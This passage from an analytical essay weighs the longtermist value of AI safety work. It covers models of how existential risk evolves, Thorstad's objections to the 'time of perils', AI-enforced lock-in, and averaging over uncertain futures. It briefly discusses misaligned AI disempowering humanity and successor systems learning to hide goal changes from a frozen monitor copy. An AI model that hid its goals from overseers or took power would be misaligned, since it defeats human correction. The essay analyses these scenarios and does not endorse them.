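Muñoz Morán then compares four paths of risk. Risk stays constant on the first and declines gradually to a final level on the second. The third is the time of perils, and the fourth adds a second dangerous period. He calls such periods great filters, the economist Robin Hanson's term for hurdles a civilisation must pass to last a long time. The time of perils has only one filter. A later filter might be the death of the sun or a meeting with hostile aliens. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* lists another possibility, in which AI with the right goals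 gets humanity through the first dangerous period but a later filter destroys humanity.

The table shows what a measure that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years is worth, in years of today's world.

| Path of risk | Value of a year stays constant | Value grows cubically | Value takes off, then levels out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00050 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradual decline | 0.00052 | 0.56 | 203 |
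| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |

If the value of a year stays constant, the measure is about 18 times as valuable in a time of perils as under constant risk. His constant-risk results correspond to a risk of 20% per century. If today's risk is the same on the other paths, the gap is about 11 with constant risk, 165 with two filters and 200 with one.

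A second filter therefore reduces the value of safety work now only slightly. The table shows a loss of about 18%, although he gives roughly 25% in the text. The loss is small because another century at 20% risk leaves humanity with four-fifths of its chance of reaching the long safe period. It would take many filters, or much deadlier ones, to narrow the gap to its size under constant risk.

Growth matters far more. With cubic growth, the measure is about 160,000 times as valuable under the time of perils as under constant risk, because the largest gains come in a distant future that humanity would otherwise be very unlikely to reach. In the last column, value takes off early, perhaps because of advanced AI, and then levels out at a very high cap. Humanity would then get much of the gain before a 20% risk per century was likely to cause extinction, so the gap would be about four million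 even if the risk never fell. Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data for fitting such a model, and that nobody should be confident in any single figure.

### If risk declines gradually

In the table, a gradual decline in risk adds only about 5% to the measure's value when the value of a year stays constant. This figure depends heavily on how quickly he assumes the risk falls and where it ends up.

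In his formula, the part of the risk above a final level shrinks by the same percentage every year. If that part halves every *H* years, its total over all time equals about 1.44*H* years of risk at its starting level. Risk that halves every century is therefore about as dangerous as a time of perils that stays at the starting level for 144 years and then ends suddenly.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% per century and falls towards 0.1%. If it halves every hundred years, humanity has about a 72% chance of surviving the decline, and the gap is about 1,800. If it halves every thousand years, the chance is 4% and the gap is a little over 100. So the gap can be wide even if risk falls gradually, but the decline has to be well under way within a few centuries.

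If risk fell to zero in this way, humanity would have some chance of surviving forever. Its expected future would then be infinitely long, and the gap between the two valuations would be infinite. Muñoz Morán proves that expected value stays finite if risk settles at any level above zero and value does not grow exponentially without limit. All twenty combinations of risk and growth he examines meet these conditions.

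### How long a measure works

Thorstad models measures that cut risk either for exactly one century or forever. Muñoz Morán lets a measure's effect last any number of years and calls this duration its persistence. A law limiting computing power for AI might last five years, until the next government repeals it, while a space-based asteroid shield might work for thousands of years.

On the time-of-perils path with constant value, a measure that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk is worth 0.0018 years of today's world if it lasts one year, 0.0089 if it lasts five and 0.088 if it lasts fifty. Its value rises almost in proportion to how long it lasts up to fifty years, but reaches only 0.21 at 500 years and 0.31 at 2,000, because little risk is left to cut after the first century.

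A second filter makes measures that last up to 500 years less valuable. But it makes a measure that lasts 2,000 years 22% more valuable, presumably because the measure is still working when the filter arrives.

Muñoz Morán doubts that many measures will last more than fifty years. Political and technological change weakens their effects, and someone else might have taken the same step later anyway. If a measure lasts ten years but another government would have introduced it after five, perhaps not all ten years should count.

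For AI, when a safety measure applies may matter more than how long it lasts. His model spreads the century's risk evenly over a hundred years, so a five-year measure can reduce only about a twentieth of it. If the whole 20% fell within the same five years as the measure, halving it would remove ten percentage points instead of 0.55, and the measure would be worth about 18 times as much to people alive today. Its longtermist value would rise by a similar factor, so the gap would hardly change. A five-year law that expired before the dangerous systems arrived would have almost no value on either valuation.

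## Judge whether surviving the AI transition would bring lasting safety

The gap reaches the thousands only if risk drops steeply soon after the AI transition and then stays low. By Ord's figures, the risk from dangers other than AI is about 7.4% a century, so that risk would have to fall to 1% or less and stay there. Thorstad thinks risk must fall by several orders of magnitude for safety work to have astronomical value. A wide gap requires a smaller drop, since a post-peril risk of 1% already gives a gap of about 250.

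In a 2022 forum comment, Carl Shulman gave seven reasons to expect risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The reference pages *Duration of the time of perils* and *Time of perils* list them. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could live through the nuclear winter, and small local supply chains could regrow after a shock. Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals people intended, would block misaligned AI and many other threats. Stable policies would also become possible, such as AI police that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

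Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%. In *Charting the precipice*, written for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard thought the probability might be below 1% for a similar scenario, in which aligned AI ends the danger and a vast, good future follows.

### A guardian AI

The most ambitious route to lasting safety comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A developer builds an aligned system well ahead of everyone else, and the system, or whoever runs it, gains enough power to find and stop dangerous projects anywhere. This ends arms races because no competitors remain. In a looser version, no single actor is in charge, and many governments and firms run aligned systems that detect new pathogens, fix insecure software and contain rogue AI faster than attackers can do harm.

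Delay has a downside on either version. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so waiting for it leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Delay then lowers total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with the other risks.

Bernard doubts that an aligned AI could do all this. Biological attack may be easier than defence. If so, the AI would have to stop people from using biological weapons, and the surveillance this takes might be politically impossible. It may be impossible to prevent a supervolcano or a gamma-ray burst. Great-power war could be even harder to prevent, and AI might make it more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers may also have to give up some capability to keep a system aligned, which would make it less able to protect people.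 And an AI that faithfully does what its owners want will also do what bad owners want.

*High risk, low reward* does not cover this route, but Thorstad discussed it in October 2025 on the podcast Into AI Safety. He said that people who accept his other objections tend to fall back on the claim that AI will get so smart so fast that it can manage every remaining risk. He thinks this claim depends on the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond human intelligence, and he has written a separate paper against that hypothesis. He also finds it suspiciously convenient that risk should be 10% or 20% now and then drop by four or five orders of magnitude for a billion years. He acknowledged that others have built models that support accelerating growth.

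His objection weakens the single-ruler version more than the looser one. A system needs an enormous advantage to disarm every rival, and accelerating self-improvement is the main reason to expect one. Stopping a new pathogen early takes cheap sensors, good filters and factories to make them, none of which requires a mind vastly beyond ours. But under the looser version, defenders must keep winning, century after century, against attackers with similar tools.

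Thorstad also said on the podcast that he thinks present risk is a lot lower than most people in this debate believe. If he is right, the gap is wide even without a guardian or a time of perils. His argument is a problem for people who, unlike him, think the danger is high and will remain so.

### Whether careful developers would keep a lead

The single-ruler version requires careful developers to stay ahead long enough to secure the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds through the transition, a careful developer would have a few months with any new capability before others could run something similar without its safeguards. That is very little time to vaccinate a population or negotiate a treaty, let alone disarm a rival state.

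The figure covers only models that companies have released. A developer's internal models could be further ahead, and a government could ban open releases once they looked dangerous.

The value of a four-month lead also depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 26% ahead, which is hardly enough to control the world. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times ahead. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the AI research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill expects growth to speed up so much that even a small lead could soon give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. So the four-month figure supports Thorstad if growth stays steady and MacAskill if it accelerates, and they disagree about whether it will accelerate.

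Space offers another way to make a lead permanent. *How to make the future better*, a later essay in MacAskill's series, considers a country or company that uses a temporary advantage to seize unclaimed resources in the solar system. It might gain a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. A Forethought podcast discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, whether America could then lock others out of space, and how rivals might fight back. If an incomplete lead provoked an attack, it would add to risk when risk is already high.

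### Institutions that could last

Whoever ends up in charge, safety for one generation adds little longtermist value. The protection has to last, and no human institution has lasted a hundred thousand years. MacAskill draws on the earlier *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, to explain how AI could change this.

Suppose a dominant government wants to fix a constitution forever. It trains an AI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and makes every military and police system loyal to it. Those systems also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones. The government stores copies of the AI in many places so that no accident can destroy it. As later versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme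 Court. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, provided each could verify what the other's systems were trained to do.

He also expects the usual causes of change to weaken. Rulers might not die, and parents and governments might choose the values of the next generation. At technological maturity, when people have made essentially every possible discovery, no new invention could upset the order. If the main extinction danger is a long series of risky inventions, that series would then end.

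MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that countries could make promises they cannot break, such as a promise to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction. That would deter a deliberate attack, but it would also turn a false alarm into a war.

The usual objection to expecting lasting safety is historical. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* says it is extremely hard for anything people do now to have predictable effects in trillions of years, with extinction as the clear exception. Competition has overturned many settled ways of life. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of Japan, whose rulers took up firearms again to resist Western colonisation, against the values of their own elite. MacAskill replies that past turmoil does not imply future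 turmoil, just as a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but still comes to rest in one slot.

He also thinks permanence could begin with a short period of security. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and those twenty to gain forty more. To use invented numbers, if the leaders have a 10% chance of losing control in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. Even if the chance stays at 10% in every period, they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, which is over 10,000 years because each period is twice as long as the one before. The same arithmetic would apply to a civilisation that used each safe period to make the next one safer.

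MacAskill argues only that values and power could persist. A lasting regime would still have to want to lower extinction risk and know how. Shulman answers that the world will keep changing until it reaches some stable condition. But extinction is stable too, and it may come first. If each century brings a 7.4% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of settling into lasting safety, humanity reaches safety about 57% of the time. If the chance of settling is 1% a century, it does so about 12% of the time. So a credence in lasting safety depends heavily on how soon safety could arrive. AI matters most to the argument here, because it might shorten the wait to decades.

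A permanent regime could also be a terrible one. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more prone than most to sadism and psychopathy. He also thinks a population designed by its rulers to love them would never rebel. Such a world might have almost no risk of extinction, and each of its centuries would count for the full value *v* in the formulas, even though the world would already have suffered an existential catastrophe under the broader definition.

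### Growing wiser

Sagan thought the trouble was that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise. Ord agrees. He treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, and hopes it will grow up and acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Bostrom allowed that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks.

Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that nobody explains how this would cut risk many times over. He considers two of the virtues, concern for all of humanity and patience. If every country acted for humanity as a whole, the largest countries would care about at most twenty times as many people as they do now, and India and China, which each hold over 15% of the world's population, only about six times as many. Even a twentyfold increase falls far short of the several orders of magnitude that the astronomical case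 requires. Patience is harder to achieve. Some countries have appointed commissioners for future generations or held citizens' assemblies, which has helped a little with climate policy, but voters will probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

However, if caring twenty times as much made the world twenty times safer, which is a generous assumption, Ord's 7.4% risk would fall to about 0.37% a century. This would widen the gap from 34 to about 680.

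There is some reason to fear movement in the other direction. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that urgent and emotional issues crowd out slow dangers, whatever their real importance. Prevention agencies lose their ability even without budget cuts, because forecasters leave when the latest crisis keeps interrupting their work. Rebuilding that expertise later would cost more than any single institution has reason to pay. The paper offers no data, but the pattern will be familiar to anyone who followed pandemic planning before 2020. MacAskill worries that if moral views improve partly because children do not inherit their parents' opinions, people who can choose their children's values may stop that improvement.

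### Richer societies buy more safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner used a 2020 model to argue that existential risk could rise and then fall as the world gets richer, even if people become no wiser. Economists have long suggested that pollution follows this path, called the environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once it is rich.

The model divides workers between two sectors. One makes consumer goods, *C*, and the other makes safety, *H*. Each sector's output depends on its workers and its own technology. Risk at any time is

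risk = *δ* × *C*<sup>*ε*</sup> × *H*<sup>−*β*</sup>

where *δ* sets the starting level, *ε* measures how strongly consumption raises risk and *β* how strongly safety lowers it. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, doubling both outputs leaves risk where it was, and doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves it. If *β* is only 0.5, quadrupling safety merely cancels the effect of doubled consumption.

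As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes worth more. So they move workers into safety work. Under Jones's formula, the best share of income to spend on safety in the earlier example was a little under 2% for a life worth 180 years of consumption. If growth raised that value to 1,000 years, the share would be about 9%.

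Aschenbrenner proved that under a range of conditions, a society that chooses the best mix drives risk towards zero quickly enough to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years. That chance depends heavily on how fast risk falls. If yearly risk starts at 0.2% and shrinks by 1% a year, total future risk adds up to 20%, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. If risk shrinks by only 0.05% a year, the total is twenty times larger and the chance is about 2%. A commenter under Thorstad's forum post suspected that the result depends almost entirely on assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast. The commenter thought removing population growth from the model would change little, but had not checked.

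Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has three objections to it. One is that risk in the model comes from consumption, while the pessimists worry about technology, especially rogue AI and engineered disease. Technology contributes to both sectors of the model, so a proof about risk from consumption may not hold for risk from technology.

Moving workers into safety work doesn't always help either. No number of workers can stop a large asteroid with today's tools, and leading pessimists oppose developing better ones because a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

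His last objection is that the model describes the best allocation, which real societies rarely choose. Safety benefits everyone, so each country would rather others paid for it. Ord has complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

Aschenbrenner's later version, written with the economist Philip Trammell, answers the first of these objections by treating technology as the source of the danger. Faster progress may then raise risk for a while, but it also shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage and sooner makes people rich enough to give up consumption for safety. The other two objections still apply. A country that spends too little on safety when it is poor may also spend too little when it is rich, and we can't use the model to work out how large the shortfall would be.

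### Settling space

One disaster can wipe out a species that lives on a single planet, and Carl Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to spread beyond its home planet. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long term. Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to colonise Mars.

Thorstad answers with Ord's estimates. Space settlement guards best against natural disasters, since an asteroid is unlikely to hit two planets at once, but Ord puts natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and climate risk at 1 in 1,000. If settlement removed both, Ord's estimate of non-AI risk would fall from 7.4% to about 7.3%, and humanity's expected future would grow from 13.5 centuries to 13.7. A colony offers little protection against the larger risks. An AI able to take over Earth could presumably take over a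 Mars colony too, and people who release a pathogen could send it there by rocket.

Spreading through space would eventually make a civilisation safer. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation spread over many light-years could have years of warning. Thorstad expects spreading that far to take many millennia, much too long for the time of perils to be short. MacAskill thinks the spread could start surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate technology. He says a few minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way. But warning helps only against slow threats, and a hostile AI could launch craft as fast as the settlers' craft.

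Thorstad cites Daniel Deudney and Émile Torres, who argue that settling space could raise existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Settlement's effect on the number of people matters far more to the gap between the longtermist and present-person value of AI safety than its effect on existential risk.

### AI could also bring new dangers

The pessimists think risk is high because people have invented very destructive things. Thorstad observes that future technology will be far more advanced than ours, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will be higher in later centuries. AI would bring that technology sooner. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature is itself a source of dangerous power, so an AI that is excellent at science and does exactly what its users ask will help them discover things that nobody should know how to make.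 If he is right, solving alignment would leave much of the danger in place.

Whether this narrows the gap depends on whether the discoveries ever run out. Suppose twenty dangerous inventions are still to come, each with a 2% chance of ending humanity, after which risk settles at 0.1% a century. If they arrive one per century, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving them all, and the gap is about 1,700. If AI brings all twenty within a few years, the chance is still 67%, but people alive today face the danger along with their descendants. Both valuations of a safety measure then fall by a third, and the gap stays at 2,500. If the faster pace doubled each risk to 4%, both valuations would fall by more than half instead of a third, but the gap would still be 2,500.

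The gap narrows sharply only if inventions like these keep coming forever, because an endless series of one-off dangers amounts to a constant background risk. MacAskill's idea of technological maturity and Nielsen's idea of dangerous knowledge are therefore competing guesses about how much dangerous science remains to be discovered.

### Eighteen premises

Bernard's *Charting the precipice* divides the whole case for putting AI safety above everything else into four claims, and those claims into eighteen premises.

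| Claim | Premises | Does later risk depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now, and people can reduce it | 1–6: advanced planning AI is possible; people will want to deploy it; aligned AI is much harder to build; some misaligned AI seeks power; some of it disempowers everyone for good; other dangers don't end humanity first | Hardly |
| Aligned AI cuts risk and keeps it very low | 7–11: it can solve the other risks; it stops later misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; bad actors never control it; no unknown dangers remain | Yes |
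| The future is long, large and good | 12–16: AI produces great value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and do well; no aliens interfere | Only through aliens |
| Morality gives that future overwhelming weight | 17–18: value adds up across people; future lives count almost fully | No |

If all eighteen premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the whole case has a probability of 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%. Bernard gives 0.00000015% for premises at 25%, which is a hundred times too high. He warns that these numbers should mean little to anyone, and he doesn't rank the premises or defend a credence for any of them. Premises 9, 10 and 11 are the hardest to believe, because each contains an "always" or a "never".

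He advises low credence because the case needs many disputed premises to all be true. But most of them don't matter for lasting safety. The gap doesn't depend on how high AI risk is now, and a longtermist has already accepted premises 17 and 18 or something close to them. That leaves premises 7 to 11. If these five are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 3% at 50% each and 24% at 75% each.

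The premises are also correlated, as Bernard notes. An AI able to prevent pandemics could probably stop a rogue AI too. Suppose we are equally likely to be in a world where such protections tend to work, with each premise 90% likely, or one where they tend to fail, with each 10% likely. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is about 30%, ten times what it would be if they were independent. For all eighteen, the chance would be 7.5%, about twenty thousand times the 0.00038% that independence implies. People who multiply a long list of cautious guesses often commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which partly means forgetting that later steps are usually more likely once the earlier ones have come true.

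The words "always" and "never" also make the premises stronger than they need to be. Suppose that each century there is a 1% chance that the AI's goals drift fatally, a 1% chance that a tyrant captures it and ends humanity, and a 1% chance that an unforeseen danger ends humanity. Premises 9 to 11 would all be false, but the total risk would still be only about 3% a century, and the gap would be a little over 80.

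Bernard mentions in a footnote that there are also routes to lasting safety that don't involve AI. If the AI route has a 3% chance of working, and growing wealth and growing wisdom each have an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 12.5%. Adding routes has limits, because some failures would defeat all of them. For example, a cheap and unstoppable weapon would end even a wise, rich, spacefaring civilisation.

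These calculations use invented inputs, so they can't settle the matter, but they do show that a credence far below 1% comes mostly from the multiplication. A credence between 10% and 40% that extinction risk falls to about 1% a century and stays there for many centuries is easier to defend than Bernard's figure or Shulman's. A fall to 0.01% would need nearly everything on the list to go well, so it warrants a much lower credence.

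### Which worlds a safety measure saves

That range is a credence about the world in general, but a safety measure only matters in worlds that it rescues, and those may be unusual. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) credits Trammell with observing that a world that needs saving is more likely to be uncoordinated, badly directed or vulnerable in the long run.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that our world is careful, with a 2% risk from AI and lasting safety afterwards, and a 20% chance that it is careless, with a 42% risk from AI and no safety afterwards. The overall AI risk is then 10%. A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth in both worlds lowers the overall risk by one percentage point, with 0.16 points coming from the careful world and 0.84 from the careless one. So someone who is 80% confident of lasting safety should give it only a 16% chance in the cases where the measure prevents an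 AI catastrophe. A measure that removed the same number of percentage points in both worlds would leave that chance at 80%. These figures are deliberately extreme, but a milder version of the effect applies to anyone who thinks the same carelessness causes both AI accidents and later disasters.

MacAskill has another reason for placing less value on preventing extinction, unrelated to later risk. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle our part of the cosmos. Extinction would then have only about a one-in-four chance of leaving this region empty. A longtermist who values such successors as much as humans should divide the gap by four, from 2,500 to about 625. AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its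 own civilisation, so anyone who wants to prevent that for the sake of the far future must also believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. People alive today would lose just as much whether or not another civilisation followed.

### What would change the estimate

Several of these disagreements are about things that people will be able to observe, some of them within a few years.

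If the lag between open and closed models grew from four months to two years, or if one alliance came to control most of the computing power, a single guardian would look more plausible, though it might not be benign. If the lag shrank to weeks, only the looser version of lasting safety, without a single guardian, would remain, and it would need a strong record of defenders beating attackers. Biology is a good test of this. If cities install cheap detection for airborne pathogens, and outbreaks end sooner each decade even as AI makes pathogens easier to design, credence in the looser version should rise. A single engineered outbreak that a well-prepared country fails to contain should lower it a good deal.

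Thorstad would have to reconsider his objection if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI and the time between doublings kept shrinking. Rapid but steady progress would support his objection, because it would give the leader no way to pull away from the rest.

Laboratories could already test part of MacAskill's recipe by freezing a copy of a system, letting its successors learn for several years, and asking the frozen copy to find where their goals have changed. If it reliably caught changes that researchers had planted, premise 9 would be easier to believe. If the successors learned to hide such changes from the frozen copy, a constitution meant to last a million years would look doubtful.

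Aschenbrenner's argument implies that countries will spend a larger share of their income on preventing catastrophe as they grow richer. An AI-driven economic boom would test this quickly. If output per person doubled and safety spending stayed at the same small share of income, the optimistic reading of his model would be doubtful, even if a perfectly rational society would have spent more.

The most informative evidence would come after the transition, from counting the discoveries made by AI-driven science. A decade that produced many new defences and few new ways for a small group to kill millions would suggest that few dangerous discoveries remain. If it instead produced several such weapons, each cheaper to make than the last, a long future would seem much less likely, even if the AI itself behaved well.

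## Average over uncertain paths of future risk

Nobody knows whether risk will fall after the AI transition, so anyone valuing a safety measure has to average over several possible futures. Averaging the risks and putting the result into 1/*r* gives the wrong answer, often by a large factor.

### Average the values, not the risks

If background risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2% per century, survivors of the AI transition can expect 5 centuries in the first case and 500 in the second. The expected future is then about 250 centuries, and the gap is about 630. Averaging the two risks first gives 10.1%, which implies only 10 centuries and a gap of 25.

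The second method goes wrong because humanity soon dies out in the dangerous world, so nearly all the centuries that anyone lives through are in the safe one. Survival is also evidence of being in the safe world. If humanity survives ten centuries, someone who began with even odds should be about 90% confident of living in the safe world, and their estimate of the risk per century should fall from 10.1% to 2.2%. After thirty centuries, it should be 0.23%. Tarsney makes the same point about his own models, in which uncertainty about a constant risk has the same effect as a risk that declines over time.

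The same thing happens with the yearly rates that Stern and Ng proposed. Someone who finds the two equally credible should give humanity about an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years, whereas using the midpoint of the two rates gives 0.4%.

### A small chance of lasting safety

Now suppose that with probability *p* the risk falls to 0.01% a century after the AI transition, and that otherwise it stays at 20% forever. Surviving the transition is worth 10,000*v* in the first case and 5*v* in the second, so on average it is worth

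*p* × 10,000*v* + (1 − *p*) × 5*v*

If *p* is 1%, this comes to about 105*v*. Someone who is 99% sure that every later century will carry a 20% extinction risk should therefore value the future about as highly as someone who is certain the risk will be just under 1%.

The table gives the gap for other values of *p* and for smaller falls in risk. These figures are new calculations using the earlier formulas.

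| Chance that risk falls (*p*) | Gap if it falls to 1% | Gap if it falls to 0.1% | Gap if it falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.05% | 12.6 | 13.7 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 13.7 | 25 | 137 |
| 1% | 14.9 | 37 | 262 |
| 10% | 36 | 261 | 2,510 |
| 50% | 131 | 1,260 | 12,500 |

The value of the saved future doubles, from 5*v* to 10*v*, when *p* reaches about 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. If risk would fall only to 0.1%, *p* must reach 0.5% for the value to double, and if risk would fall only to 1%, *p* must reach a little over 5%. So the two valuations stay as close as they are under a constant 20% risk only if a longtermist is nearly certain that risk will never fall very far, or refuses to let small probabilities determine the valuation.

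A realistic set of beliefs would include several of these paths. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance to risk staying at 20%, a 20% chance to a fall to 1%, a 4% chance to a fall to 0.1% and a 1% chance to a fall to 0.01%. The saved future is then worth about 164*v* and the gap is about 410. The fall to 0.01% contributes 100*v* of that value. If this person ruled out that fall and moved its one percentage point to the path where risk stays at 20%, the gap would drop to about 160.

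Values also have to be averaged across the possible worlds before they are divided. Suppose *p* is 1% and people alive today would live another 1,400 years in the safe world, as Bostrom imagines, but only 40 in the dangerous one. Their average stake is 0.54*v*, so the gap is 105*v* ÷ 0.54*v*, or a little under 200. Averaging the two worlds' separate gaps would instead give about 20.

### How sure can anyone be that risk will stay high?

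The philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years, because so much is uncertain, including what people will do to prepare for the dangers. *The Long-Term Future*, an introductory article on the effective altruism movement's website, puts the lower limit for this probability at about 1%.

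A 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years adds 100,000 centuries to the expected future, which by itself makes the gap about 250,000. Beckstead's rough estimate of the expected future is much larger. According to Hear This Idea's podcast write-up *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, he assumed at least a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it lasts 100 trillion. Multiplying both probabilities by 100 trillion years gives an expected future of about ten billion years.

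*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A reader asked why it should not be 0.5% or 50%, and the reply was that 5% was a subjective judgement, but 0.5% seemed clearly too low. If extinction risk would be 0.01% a century once survival is secured, the gap is wide at any of these probabilities, since even 0.5% makes it about 137.

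Shulman is more optimistic. Rethink Priorities quotes his remark that a better-than-even chance of reaching a robust state makes civilisation's life expectancy "almost as long on a log scale as with 100%". A log scale measures factors of ten, so halving the life expectancy makes little difference. A 50% chance of a 10,000-century future still gives an expected 5,000 centuries, a thousand times the five expected under a constant 20% risk per century.

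*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses the same reasoning to object to the claim that high risk cancels the value of an enormous future. For that to happen, the chance of reaching such a future has to shrink as fast as its size grows. It does in a model with a constant 20% risk per century, where humanity's chance of lasting another thousand centuries is about one in 10<sup>97</sup>, but that figure assumes certainty about the model. Someone who gives even a 1% chance to the path with 0.01% risk should put the chance of lasting that long at about 0.9%.

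Psychological research gives some reason to distrust that kind of certainty. Beckstead (2013) describes an experiment in which people answered factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The right answer lay outside the range about 46% of the time, and warning people about overconfidence did not eliminate the problem. This is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to be 99.95% sure that risk will stay high, and equally anyone who feels sure that AI will make the world safe, but it doesn't help in choosing *p*.

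### Thorstad's replies

In the discussion under his 2022 forum post, Thorstad agreed that a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis is true would, on many assumptions, give safety work astronomical value. But he disputes whether the hypothesis deserves a probability even that high.

His main reason is that the hypothesis is very specific. It requires that existential risk was moderate for a long time, then rose, and will soon fall to an almost unnoticeable level and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. Without an argument for it, he thinks, people would probably give it less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion. With a billion years of safety at stake, one chance in a million adds ten centuries to the expected future and triples the gap from 12.5 to 37, while one in a billion adds a single year.

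Others in the discussion thought Thorstad was far too confident. One reader wanted strong arguments before putting the chance that risk will fall at less than 10%. Another responded to his illustrative figure of one in 100,000 by offering him a bet at 2,000 to 1 that within ten years he would think the hypothesis more likely than not. Someone else replied that people also change their minds for cultural reasons, so winning the bet would not prove much.

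Thorstad also thinks the version of the hypothesis matters. Risk might fall by a factor of ten thousand but occasionally return to today's level, because humanity will keep inventing destructive technologies and choosing reckless leaders. Suppose risk is 0.01% in most centuries but returns to 20% in every twentieth. Humanity can then expect about 100 centuries instead of 10,000, and *p* would have to be about 5%, instead of 0.05%, to double the value of the saved future. The reply has force because a reason to expect risk to fall isn't necessarily a reason to expect it to stay low. Advocates of the hypothesis argue that safety would last, but Thorstad thinks this is harder to defend without relying on superintelligent AI.

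Thorstad prefers to combine several doubts that each cut the longtermist's estimate by a few orders of magnitude, rather than refute it with a single argument. A low credence in lasting safety might cut it by five orders of magnitude, doubt about the moral theory by one, and the chance that the future will be bad by one more. Doubt about the moral theory doesn't affect the gap, because the gap takes the longtermist view as given, but the chance of a bad future does. Suppose lasting safety has a 1% chance of leading to a good future and a 0.9% chance of leading to an equally long one that is as bad as the other is good. The gap then falls from 262 to about 37.

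The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied to Thorstad's published paper that if even one model implying extremely high stakes deserves 1% credence, the stakes are high in expectation, no matter how many credible models imply low stakes. Thorstad calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He objects that it skips the work of showing that the model deserves 1% credence. He also compares it to Pascal's wager, to which the usual reply is that there are many possible gods. Anyone who admits one unlikely hypothesis because its stakes are huge must consider the others too, including some on which survival turns out terribly.

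Chappell replied that such dystopias are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils, and that Thorstad's paper had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, which doesn't show that its probability is negligible. Thorstad does not publish his own probability because he doesn't think he has given adequate grounds for one. Both have a point. We shouldn't give a hypothesis a 1% probability just because 1% sounds modest. But a permanent 20% risk is also a specific hypothesis, and an inconclusive case against lasting safety cannot justify 99.95% confidence in that hypothesis.

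### Use the credence for the worlds a measure saves

*p* should be the chance of lasting safety in the worlds where the measure prevents a catastrophe. For the reason Trammell gave, this may be lower than the chance in surviving worlds in general. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose 1% of possible worlds are heading for lasting safety and have a 2% transition risk, while the other 99% have a 10% transition risk and stay dangerous. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk in every world lowers it by 0.2 percentage points in the first group and 1 percentage point in the second. Only about 0.2% of the worlds it rescues are then heading for safety, so the saved future is worth about 25*v* instead of 105*v*, and the gap is about 62 instead of 262.

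The opposite link is also possible. An AI powerful enough to end humanity may be more likely than a weaker one to protect it from other threats, in which case the rescued worlds would be safer than average. Nobody has measured either effect.

### The charge of fanaticism

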